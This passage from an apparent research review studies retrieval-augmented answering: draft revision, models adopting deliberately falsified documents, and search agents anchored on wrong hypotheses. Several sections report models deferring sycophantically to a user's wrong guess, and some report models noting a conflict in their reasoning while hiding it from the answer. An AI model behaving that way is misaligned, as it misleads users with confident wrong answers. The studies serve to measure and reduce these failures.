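| OLMo, DPR | 29.17 | 40.64 | 41.57 |
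| OLMo, BM25 | 29.17 | 41.77 | 42.65 |
| OLMo, BM25 reranked | 29.17 | 47.39 | 49.59 |

With Llama, drafting and then revising beat standard RAG by 4.5 points with DPR, 4.1 with BM25 and 1.9 after reranking. With OLMo, standard RAG scored higher by 0.9, 0.9 and 2.2 points, respectively.

With DPR, revision repaired 9.32% of Llama's drafts and harmed 3.05%. The rates were 10.58% and 3.33% with BM25, and 13.42% and 3.06% with reranked passages.

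With DPR, OLMo changed 4.46% of its drafts from right to wrong. Because few of its drafts were right to begin with, that was about 15% of its correct ones, compared with 6.4% for Llama. The instruction to keep a draft unless the evidence is clear evidently protected OLMo's answers less well than Llama's.

With Llama, revision's lead over standard RAG also depended on the passages. On Natural Questions, revision led by only 1.6 points with DPR, where standard RAG scored 56.65, but by 6.0 points with BM25, where standard RAG scored 48.53. On TriviaQA with DPR, standard RAG scored 77.24, below the 78.22 that Llama scored from memory, while revision reached 82.68. After reranking, revision led by 1.6 to 2.4 points on all three sets. The draft therefore helped Llama most when the passages were poor.

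### Harm from a passage that supports the draft

Better passages did not reduce harm. Reranking raised the repair rate by four points over DPR and left the harm rate where it was.

The refiner replaced Anne Boleyn with Anne of Cleves as Henry VIII's second wife, even though the search had found the correct answer. The top passage, which describes the film *The Private Life of Henry VIII*, names Anne Boleyn as the second wife, then says that Henry marries Jane Seymour and after her Anne of Cleves. The mistake came from how the refiner read a passage that lists three wives.

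More often, the passages were about something similar to the subject of the question. Asked when the Golden State Warriors won their first NBA championship, Llama correctly drafted 1947. The search returned pages about the 2015 to 2018 teams, and the refiner changed the answer to 2015. Asked who wrote the screenplay of *The Terminal*, Llama correctly drafted Sacha Gervasi. The passages were about *The Terminator*, and the refiner changed the answer to William Wisher Jr., who worked on that film.

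With DPR, 16.5% of correct drafts became wrong when none of the five passages contained an accepted answer, compared with 2.7% when at least three did. In 86% of the harmful revisions, the wrong answer appeared in the retrieved text, so the refiner was usually copying.

On PopQA, 54% of the harm with DPR came from cases where the revised answer appeared in the passages, but no passage had the question's subject as its title or contained an accepted answer. In these cases, revision made 221 of 256 correct drafts wrong and corrected only 9 of 3,194 wrong drafts. A live system can't use the full pattern as a warning sign because it would need to know the accepted answers, but it could check whether any page title matches the subject.

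### Why the model's own confidence is a poor guide

Kashani Motlagh and colleagues tested the obvious rule of keeping the drafts that the model is sure of and revising the others. They showed Llama each question with its draft, asked whether the draft was correct, and took the probability of the reply "true" as its confidence. They chose the confidence cut-off that worked best on a separate set of questions. The rule revised 85% to 93% of drafts and beat revising all of them by only 0.03 to 0.09 points.

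A system that knew for certain which drafts were right would not need anything else. It would keep those, revise the wrong ones and score 47.38 + 9.32 = 56.70% with DPR, the highest score that any choice between draft and revision can reach. With an uncertain estimate, the choice depends on what revision is likely to do. Let p be the probability that the draft is right, h the chance that revision harms a right draft, and r the chance that revision repairs a wrong one. Keeping the draft is the better choice only if

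p · h > (1 − p) · r

Across all questions with DPR, h is 6.4% and r is 9.32 / 52.62, or 17.7%. On these averages, a system should keep a draft only if it is more than 73% likely to be right. With reranked passages, r rises to 25.5% and the cut-off rises to about 80%. So if revision rarely damages right answers, a system should revise even some drafts that are probably right.

The averages don't show how widely h and r vary between questions, depending on the passages. If the search returned nothing useful, revision has little chance of correcting a wrong draft and a much higher chance of harming a right one, so it makes sense to keep even a doubtful draft. Llama's stated confidence can't reflect how useful the passages are, because it is based only on the question and the draft.

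The researchers got better results by fine-tuning Llama to decide whether to return or revise the draft, using the question, the draft and all five passages. A version trained to predict whether the draft was right beat revising every draft by 0.58 to 1.11 points, and one trained to predict the effect of revision beat it by 1.10 to 1.33 points. The difference between the two versions was statistically clear only with DPR. The gain fell to about 0.2 points when the researchers hid the passages or replaced them with another question's passages, and to between 0.56 and 0.69 points when they removed the draft.

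Even the version that predicted the effect of revision applied 38% to 46% of the harmful revisions. A model has difficulty telling useful passages from misleading ones when it already has trouble reading them.

### Choosing between the draft and a draft-free answer

For a system that can either keep Llama's draft or produce one other answer, the standard-RAG answer is a better alternative than the revision, even though Llama's revisions are more accurate than its standard-RAG answers.

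Kashani Motlagh and colleagues fine-tuned a selector on about 135,000 questions to predict which of the three answers would be correct. The selector reads the question, the draft and the passages before the revision or the standard-RAG answer exists. The researchers then limited it to certain choices. These are the accuracies, averaged over three training runs:

| Model and retrieval | Draft or revision | Draft or standard RAG | Any of the three |
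|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, DPR | 55.03 | 57.08 | 56.93 |
| Llama, BM25 | 56.39 | 58.33 | 58.33 |
| Llama, BM25 reranked | 59.04 | 61.14 | 61.02 |
| OLMo, DPR | 43.54 | 47.52 | 47.51 |
| OLMo, BM25 | 43.94 | 48.09 | 47.89 |
| OLMo, BM25 reranked | 48.82 | 53.41 | 53.25 |

Replacing revision with standard RAG as the alternative to the draft added about 2 points for Llama and 4.0 to 4.6 for OLMo, with gains on all three question sets. With Llama and DPR, the imperfect selector scored 57.08 choosing between the draft and standard RAG, while a perfect selector choosing between the draft and revision would score 56.70. The imperfect selector also scored higher with the other two retrieval setups, but a second, stricter judge model reduced these margins to between 0.06 and 0.17 points, too small to distinguish from zero.

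Standard RAG and the draft fail on different questions. In the Llama results with DPR, drafts alone scored 47.38, and the selector, using only drafts and standard-RAG answers, scored 57.08. Standard RAG must therefore have been right and the draft wrong on at least 9.70% of all questions, slightly more than the 9.32% on which revision corrected a wrong draft. But standard RAG scored only 49.12 overall, so it must also have been wrong and the draft right on at least 7.96% of questions, whereas revision made a right draft wrong on only 3.05%.

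Using standard RAG for every question discards too many correct drafts. A selector can recover many of them because the draft is still available. It can't correct a wrong draft that the refiner has kept, because both answers it can choose from are then wrong.

In the invented library example, suppose Llama drafts "Edwin Pell" and the search returns the library entry among four loosely related pages. The entry credits the design to Ada Thornbury but also mentions Pell. A refiner instructed to keep the draft in doubtful cases may well keep Pell, whereas a model that reads the same pages without a draft has no reason to favour him.

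Adding revision as a third option did not help. With Llama and DPR, the revision was the only correct answer of the three on 181 questions, and the selector chose it on about 23 of them. The third option also corrected about 57 other wrong choices between the draft and standard RAG. But it caused about 118 new mistakes, so the net result was about 38 fewer correct answers.

Ning, Li and Yu (2026), in *Revision or Re-Solving?*, also found that a draft can add little to a second attempt. They had one model review another's draft, without search, and compared the result with the reviewer answering alone. On 198 graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o-mini's drafts were right 33.3% of the time. Gemini Flash scored 87.4% when it revised those drafts, 89.9% when it answered without seeing a draft, and 90.4% when it reviewed an empty placeholder.

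In the reverse direction, the stronger model's drafts did help the weaker reviewer. Kashani Motlagh and colleagues used the same model to draft and refine, which falls between these two cases. Both studies suggest that a revision gain means little unless the second model is also tested without the draft.

### How far these results carry

The automatic judge could have inflated the number of harms by marking correct answers wrong, so one annotator graded 960 answers from 480 questions without knowing which were drafts. The annotator agreed with the judge on 93.2% of drafts and 91.6% of revisions. On the 470 questions with clear verdicts, the annotator found that revision repaired 8.5% and harmed 5.7%, a net gain of 2.8 points with a 95% interval from −0.6 to 6.1. On TriviaQA, revision lowered accuracy from 80.1% to 77.6%.

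That harm rate is well above the 3.05% to 3.33% in the main results, but the judge's rates on the audited questions were nearly the same as the audit's, with 7.9% repaired and 5.5% harmed. Weighting the three question sets equally, as the audit did, would by itself raise the judge's harm rate only to about 3.5%. Chance probably explains much of the rest, since the judge counted only 26 harms in the sample. The audit supports the judge's grading but is too small to confirm differences of one or two points between methods.

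The choice of model matters more. GPT-OSS-20B harmed only 1.24% of its drafts with DPR, 1.51% with BM25 and 1.64% after reranking. With DPR and BM25, its rates were less than half of Llama's. This left little for a selector to recover, and the gain over revising everything was 0.12 to 0.19 points. The researchers did not produce standard-RAG answers with GPT-OSS-20B, so the advantage of a draft-free alternative is untested on the study's least harmful refiner. Huang and Deng's results with CounterRefine suggest that larger models may harm even fewer drafts, although CounterRefine's drafts were already based on retrieved text.

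The models that drafted or revised answers in the study have at most 20 billion parameters, and every passage comes from one Wikipedia collection. All the questions have short answers, so the results provide little evidence about multi-step questions or long reports.

The wording of the revision prompt also affects accuracy. With a neutral prompt to pick whichever answer the evidence supports best, Llama's revisions became 0.3 to 0.9 points less accurate, so the bias towards keeping the draft helps a system that revises everything. But the neutral revisions differed from the drafts in more useful ways, and always choosing the better of draft and revision would have scored about half a point higher.

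The gains from choosing a method for each question also require a selector, which was trained on about 135,000 questions with known answers. A team without such data has to use one method for every question. In this study, the better single method was revision with Llama and standard RAG with OLMo.

### When the document itself is wrong

Wikipedia passages are mostly accurate, so the harm in *Return or Revise?* comes largely from passages that the refiner misreads or that are about something else. Documents can also be wrong about the fact in question, and *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) measured how models respond to such documents.

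The 1,294 questions came from web pages on six subjects: drug doses, sports records, recent news, dates, names and places. Each model answered first from memory, then again with an excerpt from the page, either unchanged or with the key fact altered. The alterations ranged from subtle to absurd. Numbers were multiplied by factors between 0.1 and 10, and the city Simferopol became Sevastopol in one version and "Simpsonsopolis" in another.

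The table covers the cases in which exactly one of the two sources, memory or document, was right. Each figure is a percentage of those cases:

| Model | Only memory right: gave the document's wrong answer | Only memory right: kept its own answer | Only document right: gave the document's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31.3 | 58.5 | 90.1 |
| Claude Sonnet | 40.1 | 43.6 | 88.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49.0 | 38.8 | 86.0 |
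| Llama 3 | 52.9 | 20.8 | 79.3 |
| GPT-4o | 60.8 | 32.7 | 90.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.6 | 23.7 | 84.1 |

GPT-4o and Claude Opus were about equally good at accepting a correct document, but GPT-4o switched from a correct answer to a false one about twice as often. A test with only correct documents would not have shown this difference.

Models followed a false document less often when its claim was less plausible. Asked for the maximum daily dose of the drug olanzapine for agitation, GPT-4o answered 20 mg from memory (the correct answer is 30 mg). It switched to 45 mg when an altered document gave that dose, but went back to 20 mg when the document gave 300 mg. Models also followed the document less often when they had assigned a higher probability to their own answer. Each 10-point rise in that probability went with a drop of 1 to 4.5 percentage points, depending on the subject.

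Wu and colleagues used this to build a selector that needs no fine-tuning. It compares the average word probability of the closed-book answer with that of the answer given with the document, and keeps the answer with the higher average. Answers given with a document tend to have very high probabilities whether or not they are right, so a better version ranks the two kinds of answer separately and compares the ranks. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 61.5% to 69.3% with the simple version and to 75.4% with the ranks.

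After the correction, GPT-4o accepted the document's wrong answer in about 21% of the cases where only its own answer was right, down from 61%. But it kept its own wrong answer in about 17% of the cases where only the document was right, up from 4%. These rates are double the paper's error rates, which are averages over both kinds of conflict.

This selector succeeded where Llama's stated confidence failed. One difference is that the selector compares the confidence in two answers, one of which reflects the document. The test also favours the selector, because false documents are far more common in ClashEval than in ordinary search results, so rejecting them helps much more. Wu and colleagues warn that their rates do not represent errors in everyday use.

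Pham Van and Tran tested their note-writing system on 10,942 ClashEval items, 89% of which had an altered document. With Llama 3.1 8B, GenRead scored −9.5 and their system −29.1, in correct answers minus wrong ones per 100 questions. GenRead, which writes from memory and ignores the document, declined to answer 62% of the questions. On the items with unaltered documents, it scored 53.9 points lower than their system, so it led overall only because so many of the documents were false.

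Supplying several documents helps somewhat. When Wu and colleagues added four related documents to the altered one, GPT-4o followed the false claim in 38.3% of cases instead of 58.2%, and Claude Opus in 23.7% instead of 28.7%. However, Claude Opus's accuracy with a correct document fell from 93.9% to 84.3%.

### False documents and newer models

The models in ClashEval date from 2024 or earlier, but newer ones still accept false answers from documents. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (Luo, Rath and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Qwen3.6-27B and DeepSeek V4 Pro. It used only questions that every model answered correctly on at least 80% of attempts, so a model that accepted the false answer was replacing a correct answer it usually gave.

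One question describes a patient with a stab wound to the chest whose heart sounds are inaudible. The right next step is to drain fluid from around the heart. The researchers had a language model write an authoritative-sounding article, with references, that recommends draining the chest cavity instead. When models received such an article with a multiple-choice question, they chose the article's wrong answer in most cases. They did the same with an older set of false passages but mostly resisted a third set, whose claims are obviously absurd. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 kept their own answers most often.

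Only about a third of the responses pointed out that the document conflicted with the model's stored knowledge. Every model was much more likely to keep its right answer when it pointed out the conflict, but this is a correlation, and some conflicts may be easier both to detect and to resist. Gemini and the two open models often mentioned the conflict in their reasoning but left it out of the answer, so a user would see a confident wrong answer with no warning.

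Does writing a draft first make a model harder to mislead? Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, tested this with 450 PopQA questions and a one-sentence false document for each. The table gives the percentage of answers that followed the false sentence under three conditions:

| Model | Sentence alone | Prompt quotes the model's earlier answer | Model gave its answer in an earlier turn |
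|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1 | 94.2 | 85.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4 | 98.2 | 84.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6 | 97.1 | 96.0 |

Claude and GPT-5.5 were more resistant when they had answered earlier in the conversation, though both still followed the false sentence more than four times in five. Quoting the answer back in a single prompt had much less effect, and most draft-then-check systems do this, including the refiner in *Return or Revise?*, which receives the draft as a "candidate answer". Keeping the draft in the conversation as the model's own turn might protect it better, but would presumably protect wrong drafts too. Popularity mattered, as it did with the little-known facts in the GenRead tests. Claude followed the false sentence on 95.3% of the questions about obscure subjects and 71.7% of those about well-known ones.

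Some of this deference did not reduce accuracy, since Claude's closed-book answers were right only 52% of the time and GPT-5.5's 62%. The false documents were single sentences, nearly all the subject matter was films, books and similar works, and the study has one author.

The instructions had the largest effect. Jeripity Venkata gave five models the same false sentence and told them either to use only the document or to rely on their own knowledge because the document might contain errors. When told to use only the document, all five followed the sentence every time. When told to rely on their own knowledge, GPT-5.5 followed it 6.1% of the time, Claude 7.6% and Gemini 11.8%, while the open models Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek V3 followed it 50.6% and 70.8% of the time. Telling a model to rely on its own knowledge would be a poor default, because it would also keep retrieved documents from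 correcting the model's errors, which is what makes retrieval worthwhile. But a prompt's rule for handling conflicts can change the harm rate more than the order of drafting and searching does.

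## Search agents that start from a wrong hypothesis

*Return or Revise?* paired every draft with the same five passages, so a wrong draft could only affect how the refiner read them. A search agent chooses what to read. It uses one tool to search and another to open documents, reasoning about each result before choosing its next step, until it answers or runs out of calls. An early guess can therefore change how the agent words its queries, which results it opens and when it stops, and a wrong guess may keep it from ever seeing the document that would have corrected it.

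Agents make such guesses without any prompt to write a draft. *LiveBrowseComp* traced where the key information in each query first appeared, using BrowseComp-Plus, which pairs its questions with a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents. For every model, more than half of the queries relied on information from the model's own reasoning rather than from retrieval. The share passed 60% in later rounds.

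### Invented worlds with known answers

Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, tested how a wrong hypothesis affects a search agent. They built 200 small collections of invented documents, each with one question. One question asks who wrote the Tannerholt Meridian Tables. Three documents, written as firsthand records from the time, support the right answer, Dagny Vantiel. Three later records credit Maren Corvane, and the remaining documents are unrelated. Because all the names are invented, the model can't answer from memory, and the researchers know which answer each document supports.

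The search tool matches keywords and returns up to three documents, each with a title and a snippet of nine words. The other tool opens one document in full. The agent has eight tool calls in total and starts in one of four ways:

- **No hypothesis:** the agent receives only the question.
- **Wrong hypothesis from the user:** "I believe the answer is Maren Corvane, but I'm not sure — can you check?"
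- **Right hypothesis from the user:** the same sentence with Dagny Vantiel's name.
- **The model's own hypothesis:** "Before searching, state your initial hypothesis in one sentence."

Xiao and Yu ran ten models but left Claude Fable 5 out of this comparison because it returned many empty responses, more often under some starting conditions than others.

### Three places where the search fails

The table compares a wrong user hypothesis with no hypothesis, and counts documents for the right answer as counter-evidence in both cases. The last three columns give percentages without a hypothesis and then with the wrong one, and the final column covers only the runs in which the agent opened counter-evidence:

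| Model | Accuracy lost (points) | Retrieved counter-evidence | Opened counter-evidence | Opened it and still gave the wrong candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 | 76.0 → 20.5 | 75.5 → 20.5 | 19 → 12 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.0 | 75.5 → 34.5 | 75.5 → 33.0 | 1 → 0 |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.0 | 75.5 → 66.0 | 58.0 → 25.5 | 2 → 6 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 21.5 | 75.5 → 75.0 | 74.5 → 67.5 | 23 → 45 |
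| GLM-5 | 21.2 | 75.5 → 75.3 | 75.5 → 73.7 | 1 → 25 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.2 | 75.3 → 75.4 | 75.3 → 74.4 | 5 → 18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | none detected | 75.5 → 75.5 | 73.5 → 75.0 | 0 → 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | none detected | 79.5 → 80.5 | 76.5 → 78.0 | 1 → 1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | none detected | 77.0 → 79.0 | 76.5 → 77.0 | 0 → 0 |

Luna and Sol mostly failed to retrieve the counter-evidence. With the wrong hypothesis, 79% of Luna's queries contained the wrong candidate's name, up from 14%. Each search returns at most three documents, and three documents name that candidate, so one such query can return only those three. A wrong name causes the same query drift in HyDE, but here the agent could have searched again with different words. Xiao and Yu can't tell whether Luna was looking for support for the hypothesis or copying the name from the user's message, since a keyword search gives the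 same results either way.

Qwen3-Next usually retrieved counter-evidence but often didn't open it. MiniMax M2.5, GLM-5 and Haiku 4.5 opened it nearly as often as before, but gave the wrong candidate more often. In these worlds, an agent that has read both sides still has to decide that firsthand records outweigh later ones, so some of these errors come from weighing the sources badly.

Sadhu, Shahad and Marino (2026), in *DERELAB*, found a similar failure in a test that involved no search. They gave nine models invented facts one at a time and asked after each one whether a conclusion still held and whether the new fact had strengthened or weakened it. Nearly all the models handled facts that supported their current belief more accurately than facts that contradicted it. Several correctly said that a fact weakened the conclusion but didn't change their verdict on whether it held.

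### Trust in the user

The wrong hypothesis in this experiment comes from a user, so the losses may partly reflect deference. Xiao and Yu acknowledge that confirmation bias, trust in the user or sycophancy (a tendency to agree with the user) could explain their results. Some trust is reasonable, because the documents are split three against three and the user may have relevant knowledge.

A right hypothesis from the user raised accuracy by 2.0 to 30.5 points, with the largest gain for Luna. If users are right with probability u, Luna's average change in accuracy is about 30.5u − 43.5(1 − u), which is positive only when u is above 59%. Opus 5 lost nothing detectable from a wrong hypothesis, so there is little reason to keep the user's guess out of its prompt.

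### When the hypothesis is the model's own

Asking the model to state its own hypothesis, the closest match to draft-first prompting, had smaller and less consistent effects. It changed accuracy by between −6.0 and +9.5 points compared with no hypothesis, and only the 9.5-point gain, for GLM-5, was statistically clear.

This doesn't show that a wrong draft is harmless. A model whose training data never mentioned the Tannerholt Meridian Tables could name Maren Corvane only by luck. But a draft written from memory about a real subject can name a plausible wrong person, and the search can then return pages about that person.

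Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026), in *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, tested drafts of that kind on BrowseComp-Plus. They recorded a wrong closed-book answer from each model and put it back into the conversation. In their first experiment, the models had no search tool and read passages that contained the right answer. The table shows how accuracy changed, in points, compared with the same passages and no earlier answer:

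| Model | Model's own earlier turn: "The answer is …" | User insists on the answer and asks for confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 35B | 0.0 | −3.5 |
| Gemma 4 31B | −1.1 | −2.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | −2.0 | −12.6 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 30B | −16.1 | −32.9 |

After giving a wrong answer, three of the four models reached the correct one almost as often as if they had never given it. In Jeripity Venkata's experiment, an earlier answer in the model's own turn made it somewhat less likely to accept a false document, but Nemotron's earlier answer also made it less likely to accept true documents. The user's insistence reduced accuracy more than the model's own statement did for all four models, though the two conditions also differ in wording. GPT-OSS-120B lost accuracy mostly by declining to answer, not by agreeing with the user.

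Hedging the draft helps when the evidence is poor. Pagadala and colleagues also supplied passages that were on topic but lacked the answer. When the model had stated its earlier answer flatly, 81.8% of the responses that committed to an answer repeated it, compared with 58.6% when the model had written "My best guess is" and added that it wasn't sure. The flat statement also lowered the rate at which Gemma declined to answer by 31.9 points. CounterRefine asks for a draft without hedging, which suits a search query but may make the model less likely to abandon the draft.

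Another option is to hide the draft from the model, as Chain-of-Verification does. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) gave models advice on a question they had already answered. Models changed their answer 17.2% of the time when they could see their first answer and 33.2% of the time when it was hidden.

### Guesses taken from the first page

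An agent with no starting hypothesis can pick one up from its first search. In a separate experiment, Xiao and Yu gave agents three tool calls and a first results page that always held the same three documents, one for the right candidate, one for the wrong candidate and one neutral. They varied only whether the right or the wrong candidate's document came first. Putting the wrong candidate's document first raised the share of wrong-candidate answers by 7.6 to 66.0 points in nine models, and by an uncertain amount in Claude Fable 5. When the prompt supplied all the evidence in full, order had a detectable effect only on Qwen3-Next. The comparison isn't exact, because the prompt version also gave every model more to read.

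Earlier searches can also keep an agent on an unproductive line. The researchers started some agents with a record of ten dead-end searches and others with ten neutral searches of equal length. Qwen3-Next switched to a productive line of search in 87% of runs after the neutral record and in 23.5% after the dead-end record. For other models, the dead-end record lowered the rate by 0 to 17.4 percentage points. Describing the dead-end work as the agent's own or as another assistant's made no detectable difference, which suggests that the content of earlier work matters more than who did it.

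### Telling the agent to look for counter-evidence

Xiao and Yu tried two additions to the system prompt. One told the agent to search explicitly for evidence against its leading hypothesis before answering. The other told it to open at least one source for each candidate it had seen. They tested both on six models that had received the wrong user hypothesis. Each cell gives the change, in points, in how often the agent opened counter-evidence and then in accuracy:

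| Model | Read both sides | Seek evidence against the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +21.0 / +21.0 | +39.5 / +40.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +20.0 / +16.5 | +34.0 / +30.0 |
| Qwen3-Next | +4.0 / +1.5 | +22.5 / +23.0 |
| GLM-5 | +0.5 / +11.2 | +1.5 / +30.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −1.0 / −2.0 | +0.5 / −1.0 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | +4.0 / −12.5 | +7.0 / −10.5 |

Instructing the models to seek evidence against the hypothesis recovered nearly all of Sol's 42.0-point loss and most of Luna's and Qwen3-Next's. These models had failed to retrieve or open the right documents, and the instruction led them to do so. GLM-5 was already opening those documents, so its gain must have come from how it used them.

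MiniMax M2.5 opened counter-evidence more often and became less accurate, possibly because the instruction applies to whatever the agent currently believes. If MiniMax had already moved to the right candidate, looking for evidence against it would lead to the three documents that support the wrong one. Xiao and Yu didn't test this explanation or try the instructions on hypotheses that the models wrote themselves, and they describe the whole comparison as exploratory.

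In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) used a number game from a 1960 psychology experiment to study the habit of seeking confirmation. The model sees three numbers that fit a hidden rule. In each of 45 rounds, it guesses the rule, proposes another three numbers, and is told whether they fit. Suppose the numbers are 2, 4, 6, the hidden rule is "any increasing numbers", and the model guesses "numbers that go up by two". If it tests 8, 10, 12, it learns that they fit, which doesn't reveal its mistake. If it tests 1, 2, 3, which its guess rules out, it learns that they also fit, so the guess must be too narrow.

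The researchers tested eleven set-ups, including three Qwen models that were each run with and without reasoning. For every 100 tests that fitted the model's current guess, the models proposed only 14 to 72 that contradicted it. The set-ups found the rule between 6% and 73% of the time, and those that proposed more contradicting tests tended to find it more often.

Two prompts developed for human players helped when reasoning was on. One tells the model to take a property of its last test and try the opposite. The other tells it to look for two rules at once, one for the numbers that fit and one for those that don't. Averaged over the two prompts, success in the six set-ups with reasoning on rose from 42% to 56%. Without reasoning, average success rose from 19% to 25% with the first prompt but fell to 13% with the second.

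Jhaveri and colleagues then trained Qwen3 models on moves produced under the "opposite" prompt, so that the models would test their guesses without being told to. The 8-billion-parameter model's success nearly tripled after training on the 32-billion-parameter model's moves. After training on its own moves, the smaller model solved 60% of a set of competition maths problems with up to five retries, compared with 33% before training. The larger model's gain on the same problems was not statistically significant.

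The game's replies are always true, whereas a search may return documents that are wrong, off the subject or in conflict. A test that fits the guess also isn't always a mistake. Searching with a wrong draft led ReFeed to the page that corrected the release date of *Deadpool 2*. Jhaveri and colleagues similarly note that a confirming test can expose a guess that is too broad, and they leave question answering and agents with tools to future work.

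Some systems use a separate agent to find objections. *FALCA* (2026) prompts this agent to attack a candidate answer, look for refuting evidence before supporting evidence, and leave the final choice to the main agent. This avoids the ambiguity that may have misled MiniMax, because the second agent attacks a named candidate instead of its own current belief.

### From invented worlds to real search

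Xiao and Yu's documents have a median length of 17 to 18 words, and a nine-word snippet often shows which candidate a document supports. An agent therefore loses less information by not opening one than by skipping a long web page. Each collection holds at most 29 documents, and a keyword search can return a full page of results for the wrong candidate. The even split between the two candidates also makes a user's opinion unusually influential. The sizes of the losses therefore don't carry over to ordinary search, and each of the three failures needs to be tested separately on real documents.

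The retrieval failure has the least support so far. Pagadala and colleagues ran Qwen3.5 and Nemotron as search agents on 100 BrowseComp-Plus questions, with up to 20 rounds of tool use. Some runs began with a hedged wrong guess in the model's own turn, usually one of its own closed-book answers. These are percentages of runs, except that the last column gives the average share of answer-bearing documents retrieved:

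| Agent and starting guess | Correct | Repeated the wrong guess | Answer-bearing documents retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, none | 29 | 2 | 50.4 |
| Qwen3.5, wrong | 26 | 10 | 51.4 |
| Nemotron, none | 13 | 3 | 24.6 |
| Nemotron, wrong | 19 | 21 | 31.4 |

Starting from a wrong guess made both Qwen3.5 and Nemotron more likely to give that guess as their answer, but it didn't reduce the retrieval of useful documents. Accuracy barely changed for Qwen3.5 and rose for Nemotron. Differences of a few points can arise by chance, since two runs of Qwen3.5 with no guess scored 29 and 25. The pages Qwen3.5 retrieved after a wrong guess differed from those of a run with no guess about as much as, or less than, two runs with no guess differed from each other. The test did not include Luna and Sol, which had the worst retrieval failures in the invented worlds.

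The study also compared guesses from the user with guesses from the model. Over 300 runs each, Qwen3.5 repeated a user's wrong guess 20.0% of the time and its own 11.7% of the time, compared with 20.7% and 17.7% for Nemotron. With identical wording for both speakers, the difference averaged zero, as Qwen3.5 followed the user more and Nemotron followed the user less. Deference to the user may depend as much on how the guess is phrased as on who makes it.

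In real collections, agents leave useful pages unopened even without a wrong hypothesis. On 25 or 26 questions per model, Pagadala and colleagues put a page containing the answer at the top of the first results. The agents opened a decisive source in 36% to 46% of runs, with or without the wrong hypothesis. Placing the decisive passage in the prompt raised accuracy over ordinary search by 57.1 points for Qwen3.5 and 26.0 for Nemotron. Even then, Nemotron kept searching to its limit in 19 of 51 runs and returned no answer.

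Many errors also occur after an agent has found the evidence it needs. In *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2026) sorted the errors of six agents by whether the search had ever returned a document sufficient for the right answer. It had in 35.9% to 48.4% of the errors by five of the agents, and in 52.0% of those by Kimi K2.6. Liu and colleagues didn't give the agents starting hypotheses, so these figures measure how often each kind of failure occurs but not how often an early guess causes it.

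An agent can also abandon a correct guess. *LiveBrowseComp* removed every supporting document from the collection and let six models search what remained. At least one of four attempts was right for 26.1% of questions without any search, but for only 6.2% with this search. *LiveBrowseComp* concludes that agents search mainly to confirm what they already believe. The same result shows that they often drop a belief when the search doesn't confirm it.

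On the live web, the quality of the starting hypothesis affects research reports. *DeepRewind* (Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues, 2026) had GPT-4o rank five competing beliefs about a research question, then started from either the most or the least plausible one. On one benchmark, reports contained 17.5% of the reference findings when starting from the most plausible belief and 12.9% when starting from the least plausible. The share of accepted conclusions that later evidence overturned was 24.0% with the most plausible belief and 46.4% with the least plausible.

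Abaskohi and colleagues add a check before the agent accepts a conclusion. A model call estimates how hard the conclusion would be to undo, and the system blocks it if the risk is too high. If later evidence contradicts an accepted conclusion, the system withdraws it along with the plans and draft text that depend on it. When the agent started from the weakest belief, this method cut the share of overturned conclusions to 20.2% and raised coverage of the reference findings to 17.9%, but increased running time by about 14%. GPT-5.4 also gained 3.8 points of coverage on that benchmark, but they tested the weak starting beliefs only on GPT-4o.
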